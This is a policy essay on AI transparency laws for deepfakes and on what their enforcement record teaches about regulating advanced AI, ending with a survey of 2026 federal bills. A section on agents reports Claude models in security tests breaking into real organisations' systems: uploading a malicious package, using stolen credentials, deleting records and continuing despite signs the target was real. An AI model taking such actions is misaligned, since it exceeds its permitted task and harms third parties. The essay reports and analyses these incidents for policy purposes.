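California's law applied to generative AI services with more than one million monthly visitors or users, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The companies providing them had to put a hidden disclosure in their output, let users add a visible one, and offer the public a free tool for detecting AI output. TechInformed points out that the law's definition of a covered company included those that generate text, but the duties applied only to images, video and audio.

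The *California AI Transparency Act* lets users choose whether to include a visible label. If they include one, it must be clear and, where feasible, permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Someone who wants to deceive people will decline the label, so the hidden disclosure is the part that matters for deepfakes.

Legislators had postponed the start from January to August 2026 to match the EU's timetable, according to the National Law Review. The two laws still differ:

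| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California's Act, as it began in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Any size | More than one million monthly visitors or users |
| Output | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| Hidden mark | Required | Required |
| Visible label | Deployers must label deepfakes and some text | Developers must offer users the option |
| Detector | Required | Required, free of charge |
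| Platforms | Encouraged to preserve marks | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 |

The Californian version in the table lasted eight weeks. On 30 September the governor signed SB 1000, which took effect immediately and removed the one-million threshold. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California. SB 1000 also narrowed an exemption for media and entertainment and rewrote the duties on detection and disclosure.

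Removing the threshold closes a gap, because someone can make a convincing fake as easily on a service with 10,000 users as on one with ten million. It also puts a heavier burden on small developers, who had little warning. An amateur who puts an image generator online may now have to add hidden disclosures, but anonymous operators of nudification sites, who already ignore other laws, will probably ignore this one too.

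The Act sets daily penalties for continuing violations, according to OneTrust, a compliance software company. It is unclear whether anyone enforced the original version before it changed. A prosecutor who found an unmarked picture from August would now have to work out which duties applied when it was made.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

California expanded its Act despite several attempts in Washington to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the department would have to win a case or Congress would have to pass a statute.

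WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a "growing tension at the heart of U.S. AI governance" in the days before the governor's signing deadline. Governor Newsom showed no sign of retreating, and his office announced the last day's signings under the title *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). It is unclear whether the Justice Department has taken any action against the AI Transparency Act in particular.

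A company could also challenge the compulsory marks under the First Amendment, but that argument seems weaker here than it was against election deepfake laws. A hidden mark identifying a picture as AI-made doesn't interfere with jokes, and the requirement applies regardless of the picture's political message.

### What a regulator can check

The duty on developers to mark AI output is one of the easiest in any synthetic media law to verify. As with China's labels, an inspector can generate, say, a hundred pictures with the company's system and run the company's detector on them. If half of them have no mark, the company has clearly breached the duty.

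The quality of the marks is much harder to judge. Suppose the inspector crops the hundred pictures and the detector recognises only 70. The Act limits the duty to what is technically feasible, so the company can reply that no available technique would have done better. The inspector would then need to test competitors' marks in the same way. Under the Commission's guidelines, feasibility doesn't depend on what an individual company can afford, which helps the inspector slightly.

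Downloadable ("open-weight") models are another difficulty. An inspector can check whether the published version adds a mark, but users may be able to switch marking off in their own copies. WITNESS's list of areas to strengthen also included requirements for these models.

As of its last update in early November, the European Commission's page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) mentioned no investigation or fine under Article 50. This is weak evidence that there have been none, since the Commission or a national authority could announce a case elsewhere. It would also be early for a case, because the marking duty for older systems began only on 2 December, as Jarovsky notes. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the rules can complain to a market surveillance authority.

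Article 50 may already have changed what some companies do. Anthropic set out its plans for marking text in the month the duty began, which is probably not a coincidence. The law's influence on other companies is hard to separate from what they were doing anyway. Meta, for example, had announced its approach to labelling AI content in February 2024, well before the duty applied (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*).

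### What the viewer learns after sharing

Suppose someone makes a fake picture of a flood with a service that fully complies with the code, and a friend shares it in a group chat. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency", because the developer has obeyed the law but the people in the chat still don't know the picture is fake.

The AI Act requires that people get clear information "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". For hidden marks, the Commission interprets this in its guidelines as the moment when someone opens a detector to check where the content came from. This interpretation is convenient for developers, but it does little for people who suspect nothing, since they have no reason to check and are the most likely to be fooled.

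The best reply is that hidden marks are mainly useful to intermediaries. A platform can read them automatically and label the picture for everyone, so viewers don't have to do anything. A newspaper can check a reader's video before publishing it. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, from Senator Josh Becker's office, makes a similar case, presenting the Act as a behind-the-scenes change that will leave websites looking much the same.

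But this works only if the mark survives the upload and the platform looks for it. The AI Act doesn't require platforms to preserve the mark or look for it. The Digital Services Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way for very large platforms to reduce risks, but they can choose another. Marks are harder to detect in private chats, especially where encryption prevents the company from seeing the picture. A private individual who makes a fake usually doesn't have to add a visible label either.

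California's next deadlines could therefore matter more to viewers than the one in August. The Act will apply to large platforms, and to sites that let people download AI models, from 1 January 2027, and to makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028. A camera that signs photographs as it takes them can provide evidence that they are genuine, which marking AI output cannot do. But people will keep using older cameras for years, so viewers would be wrong to assume that every unsigned photograph is fake.

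## How far the lessons apply to more capable AI systems

A regulator can easily check whether an image generator marks its output. It is much harder to find out whether a chatbot would help someone build a biological weapon, or whether an AI agent, which carries out long computer tasks by itself, would break into a stranger's database. How much regulators of such systems can learn from the record on synthetic media depends on why some duties worked and others didn't.

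### Five conditions for enforcement

The few dozen cases since 2019 suggest five conditions that make a duty easier to enforce. Because the conditions are inferred from those cases, they will fit them better than new ones.

- The harm shows in the output. Anyone who sees a sexual fake of a colleague can tell what is wrong with it, whereas the harm in an election deepfake depends on who is watching.
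- A victim complains. One of James Strahler's victims went to the police, and a licensing company sued over Ultraman. Few people have a similar reason to report a missing label.
- The defendant is within reach. Briver, in New Mexico, settled with San Francisco, while the city was still trying to serve papers on an operator in China.
- The conduct was already unlawful. Older crimes account for most of Strahler's sentence, and the fine for the Biden robocall rested on a caller ID law.
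- Outsiders can test compliance. An inspector can check ByteDance's labels by using its apps.

The conditions aren't equally important. Complaints and outside tests both alert enforcers to problems, so one can replace the other. The Chinese case against ByteDance, for example, came from inspections. A new duty can change conduct quickly, as when xAI restricted Grok in Minnesota. A defendant is harder to dispense with, though American officials seized CFAKE.com without first arresting anyone in the United States.

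Enforcement can fail even when most of the conditions are met. Steve Kramer admitted arranging the Biden robocall, but a jury acquitted him. The conditions also leave out the First Amendment, which did more than any of them to stop the election laws in California and Hawaii. A rule about what a chatbot may tell people would probably face a First Amendment challenge too.

The table compares a sexual deepfake on a social network with three dangers from more capable systems.

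| | Sexual deepfake | Biological advice in a private chat | Agent that breaks into a computer | Downloadable model with no operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harm show? | Yes | Often only to an expert | In the developer's logs | Only when someone misuses it |
| Will a victim complain? | Often | Not before an attack | Only if she notices | Only after misuse |
| Is a defendant within reach? | Sometimes | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Perhaps the user |
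| Is it already unlawful? | Mostly | Making the weapon is, but the advice may not be | Yes for a person who means to do it | Misuse is, but publishing the model may not be |
| Can outsiders test for it? | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, but too late |

### Dangerous biological advice

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily, and it gives him a useful answer. Nobody else sees the conversation. The answer may look like ordinary laboratory advice, because a vaccine researcher could need some of the same steps. The man could also split his request into 20 questions that each look harmless. There is no victim yet, and if he later attacks someone, the victim is unlikely to know that a chatbot helped him.

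Nudification sites also deliver their product privately to individual customers, but San Francisco could use the sites' own advertising to show what they were for. The developer of a general chatbot doesn't advertise help with weapons. The Alien Chat convictions in Shanghai show that courts can punish developers for private conversations, but users had reported that app, and its developers had told the model to ignore the law.

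Making a biological weapon is a serious crime, but explaining biology usually isn't, so a law covering a chatbot's advice would probably need to place a new duty on the developer, who is easy to find. A regulator could test compliance by sending the chatbot thousands of dangerous requests. Experts would have to judge the answers, and the regulator would have to keep the requests and answers secret, so outside researchers couldn't repeat the test as easily as they could with Grok's pictures.

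Someone would also have to set a pass mark, which the EU's code on marking AI output did not do. An image generator that blocks 99.9% of requests for nudes might be good enough. If 10,000 people asked a chatbot for help with a weapon, blocking 99.9% of the requests would still let ten people get an answer. Most of them might lack the skill or equipment to use it, but one person who had both could do more damage than all the others.

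### An agent that breaks into computers

In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published a detailed account of this danger, assessing four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The same outside partner had built all the tests, and Anthropic had named it as Irregular in its July account of the first three incidents. In each test, the model was instructed to find a secret on a target machine and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet.

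Claude Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into several accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

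Anthropic found the first three of these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts, so an intrusion from January was discovered only in August. No victim's complaint led Anthropic to any of these cases. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, using software to select 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely, and found no others of similar severity. A company whose records have disappeared may know that it was attacked, but it can't run such a search.

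Breaking into a computer is a crime when a person does it intentionally. Here the people running the tests meant to simulate an attack, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that any human intended a real one. The model's written reasoning doesn't help much to establish intent either. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but when Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the target was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

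The case for outside testing is mixed. Anthropic's own audits before release hadn't led it to expect misbehaviour this severe, partly because the company had never set a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A regulator's audit could easily have missed the problem for the same reason. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it built a test in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, though only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

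The intrusions also happened during testing with safeguards switched off, so a law that requires more such testing should regulate how companies carry it out. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the test machines had been isolated from the internet. An inspector can check a network connection without understanding why a model does what it does, so a rule requiring that isolation would be far easier to enforce than a rule against recklessness. Anthropic rightly argues, though, that a model should behave well even when such barriers fail.

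An investigator who wants to look beyond an AI system's outputs needs access to the company's records and staff. Anthropic agreed to give both to METR, an independent evaluator, for an initial eight weeks. The agreement was voluntary, and a less willing company could decline.

### A downloadable model with no operator

Suppose someone publishes the files of a powerful model under a false name and disappears. People run copies on their own machines, so there is no company to fine or account to close. Researchers can download the model and send it as many requests as they like, so they can test it more thoroughly than any chatbot. But by then it is too late to change the copies other people have.

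The Hangzhou court could order a platform to delete its Ultraman LoRAs. A similar order against sites hosting a dangerous model would make the model harder to find but wouldn't remove copies already on people's computers. After that, the police can only pursue people who misuse the model, one at a time, as American prosecutors do with people who publish sexual deepfakes.

The best time to enforce a duty is therefore earlier, during the model's training. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). At 400 trillion useful operations per second each, 100,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach that figure. A company with that many chips has buildings, investors and a large electricity bill, so it is much easier to find than the owner of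 a nudification site.

This advantage may not last. If training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, and those models could fall below the threshold. Someone could also steal a model or strip the safeguards from one that its developer released. The bill counts later "substantial modification" towards the 10²⁶ operations, but its higher tiers depend on how much a developer has spent on AI, so they would not cover an amateur working alone.

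### Punish the user, sue the developer or test the model

xAI has argued for relying on general law, at least for sexual deepfakes, in its challenge to Minnesota's ban. It may take a different view of biological weapons. This approach leaves harmless uses alone, and Strahler's sentence shows how severe older laws can be. But it depends on finding a person who meant to do harm. In the Claude intrusions there may have been no such person, and after a biological attack a conviction would come too late for the victims.

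Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, wants to make developers easier to sue. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that her draft CLAIM Act covers harm caused by a developer's AI agents. Developers know the most about their systems and can fix them for everyone at once, as xAI did on X. Liability also doesn't require a regulator to predict every danger.

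The details of liability rules matter a lot. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed one blueprint for AI regulation and called liability for severe harms the hardest part to pin down, because the blueprint stated it as a single principle without a workable standard. The EU and Minnesota already differ on one such detail, whether good safeguards are a defence.

Liability could also discourage companies from looking for harm their systems have caused. By searching its transcripts and notifying the victims, Anthropic gave them information they could use to sue it. A company that never looked would have less to disclose, so a liability law would work better alongside a duty to keep records and report incidents. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. If a company worth $100 billion risks causing $1 trillion in damage to others, it stands to lose at most a tenth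 of that, and its insurer probably wouldn't cover the rest.

Other people want testing or approval before release. In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies deploy them, including for internal use. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies. That month, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, endorsed independent monitors inside AI companies. He argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation could make all companies accept them.

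Testing has the great advantage that it does not require a victim, and it is the only one of the three approaches that directly addresses a downloadable model before people start copying it. Its main weakness is that a test may miss the danger, as Anthropic's did. The government also needs enough qualified testers. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that a testing requirement would bind only as far as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could keep up with new models.

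It is also unclear who should do the testing. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do it at first, because no private market for independent checks exists yet, and should approve any private testers who take over later. The Institute for Security and Technology thought that, because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors built from scratch.

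### The federal bills of 2026

In 2024, California tried to require safeguards before release with SB 1047. The bill would have made developers assess risks, submit their safeguards to outside audit, and hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to a legislative committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). Governor Newsom vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills then shifted from liability towards making developers publish their safety plans.

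In 2026 members of Congress went back to stronger measures. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the much longer draft it was based on (*Congress moves at tech pace*). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

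Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They divide on how much the government decides for itself:

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
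| Before release | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

MONITOR's licence would be the clearest answer to a dangerous downloadable model, because a developer would need approval before publishing it. It would not stop a developer abroad who ignores American law, or someone who leaks a stolen model.

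The SAFE draft comes closest to covering the Claude intrusions. It would require testing models before both internal use and release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions against third parties, so liability would not depend on finding a human who meant to attack the victim. Government evaluators might still miss what Anthropic missed, and they would have to run their own tests safely.

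SAFE would also allow CAISI to limit how fast a developer's AI capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of its work. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The other bills contain nothing comparable. SAFE's power to halt a dangerous model in an emergency would begin almost immediately, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long.

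Every bill adds rules for capable systems on top of general law. The sponsors defend this by pointing to the companies' record. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from her office, Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Maloy says more mildly that companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide use.

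Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it even harder to stop a dangerous release.

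A high threshold protects developers from a regulator who blocks models over minor faults. Nothing Anthropic has reported about the Claude intrusions comes close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A regulator would have to argue that the intrusions were warnings of much worse harm, and the developer would dispute how severe that harm would be.

Proposals have also differed on whether to keep state laws. A Senate draft reported in September combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, but would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. All three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. This would limit the harm if Congress got the federal standard wrong, though companies would have to follow several sets of rules.

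As of early December 2026, none of these proposals was law. Unless Congress acts within weeks, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them when a new Congress meets in January.

### Learning from failures

Lawmakers could correct the rules on deepfakes because they saw so many failures. China eventually defined what counts as a "prominent" label, and California gave public prosecutors explicit power to sue over sexual deepfakes. These corrections came too late for many victims, but lawmakers could try again after each failure.

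Frequent harm also makes it easier to tell whether a fix works. Grok posted so many pictures in January that AI Forensics could measure the effect of xAI's restrictions within days. The effect of a rule against rare catastrophes is much harder to measure. Suppose a danger has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a new law halves that to 1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 82% without the law and 90% with it. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be almost no evidence that the law worked, and a country might not be willing to accept even one disaster to find out.

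Newsom accepted part of this argument even as he vetoed SB 1047, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". The argument is a good reason to place some duties on developers before anyone has been hurt, especially for models that nobody can recall once they are public. It applies less to ordinary misuse of a chatbot or an image generator, where courts and regulators will have plenty of cases to learn from.

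But rules written in advance can easily target the wrong thing. Texas's 2019 law covered only video, so it did not apply to the mailer about Dade Phelan, but legislators could see that gap afterwards. A safety standard that tested for the wrong biological danger might look successful for years. An approval system could also block a useful model that would have done no harm, and that mistake would be just as hard to notice.

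Studying near misses can partly solve this problem, because they are more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults. The Claude intrusions revealed a weakness in Anthropic's tests with far less harm than a catastrophe would have caused. How much regulators learn this way depends on which incidents companies must report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft behind the FRONTIER Act with California's and New York's laws on advanced AI. The draft's definition of a "critical safety incident" doesn't require actual harm, which makes it better suited to catching near misses. But unlike the state laws, it doesn't cover a model that uses deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring, which a regulator would surely want to hear about before it caused any damage.
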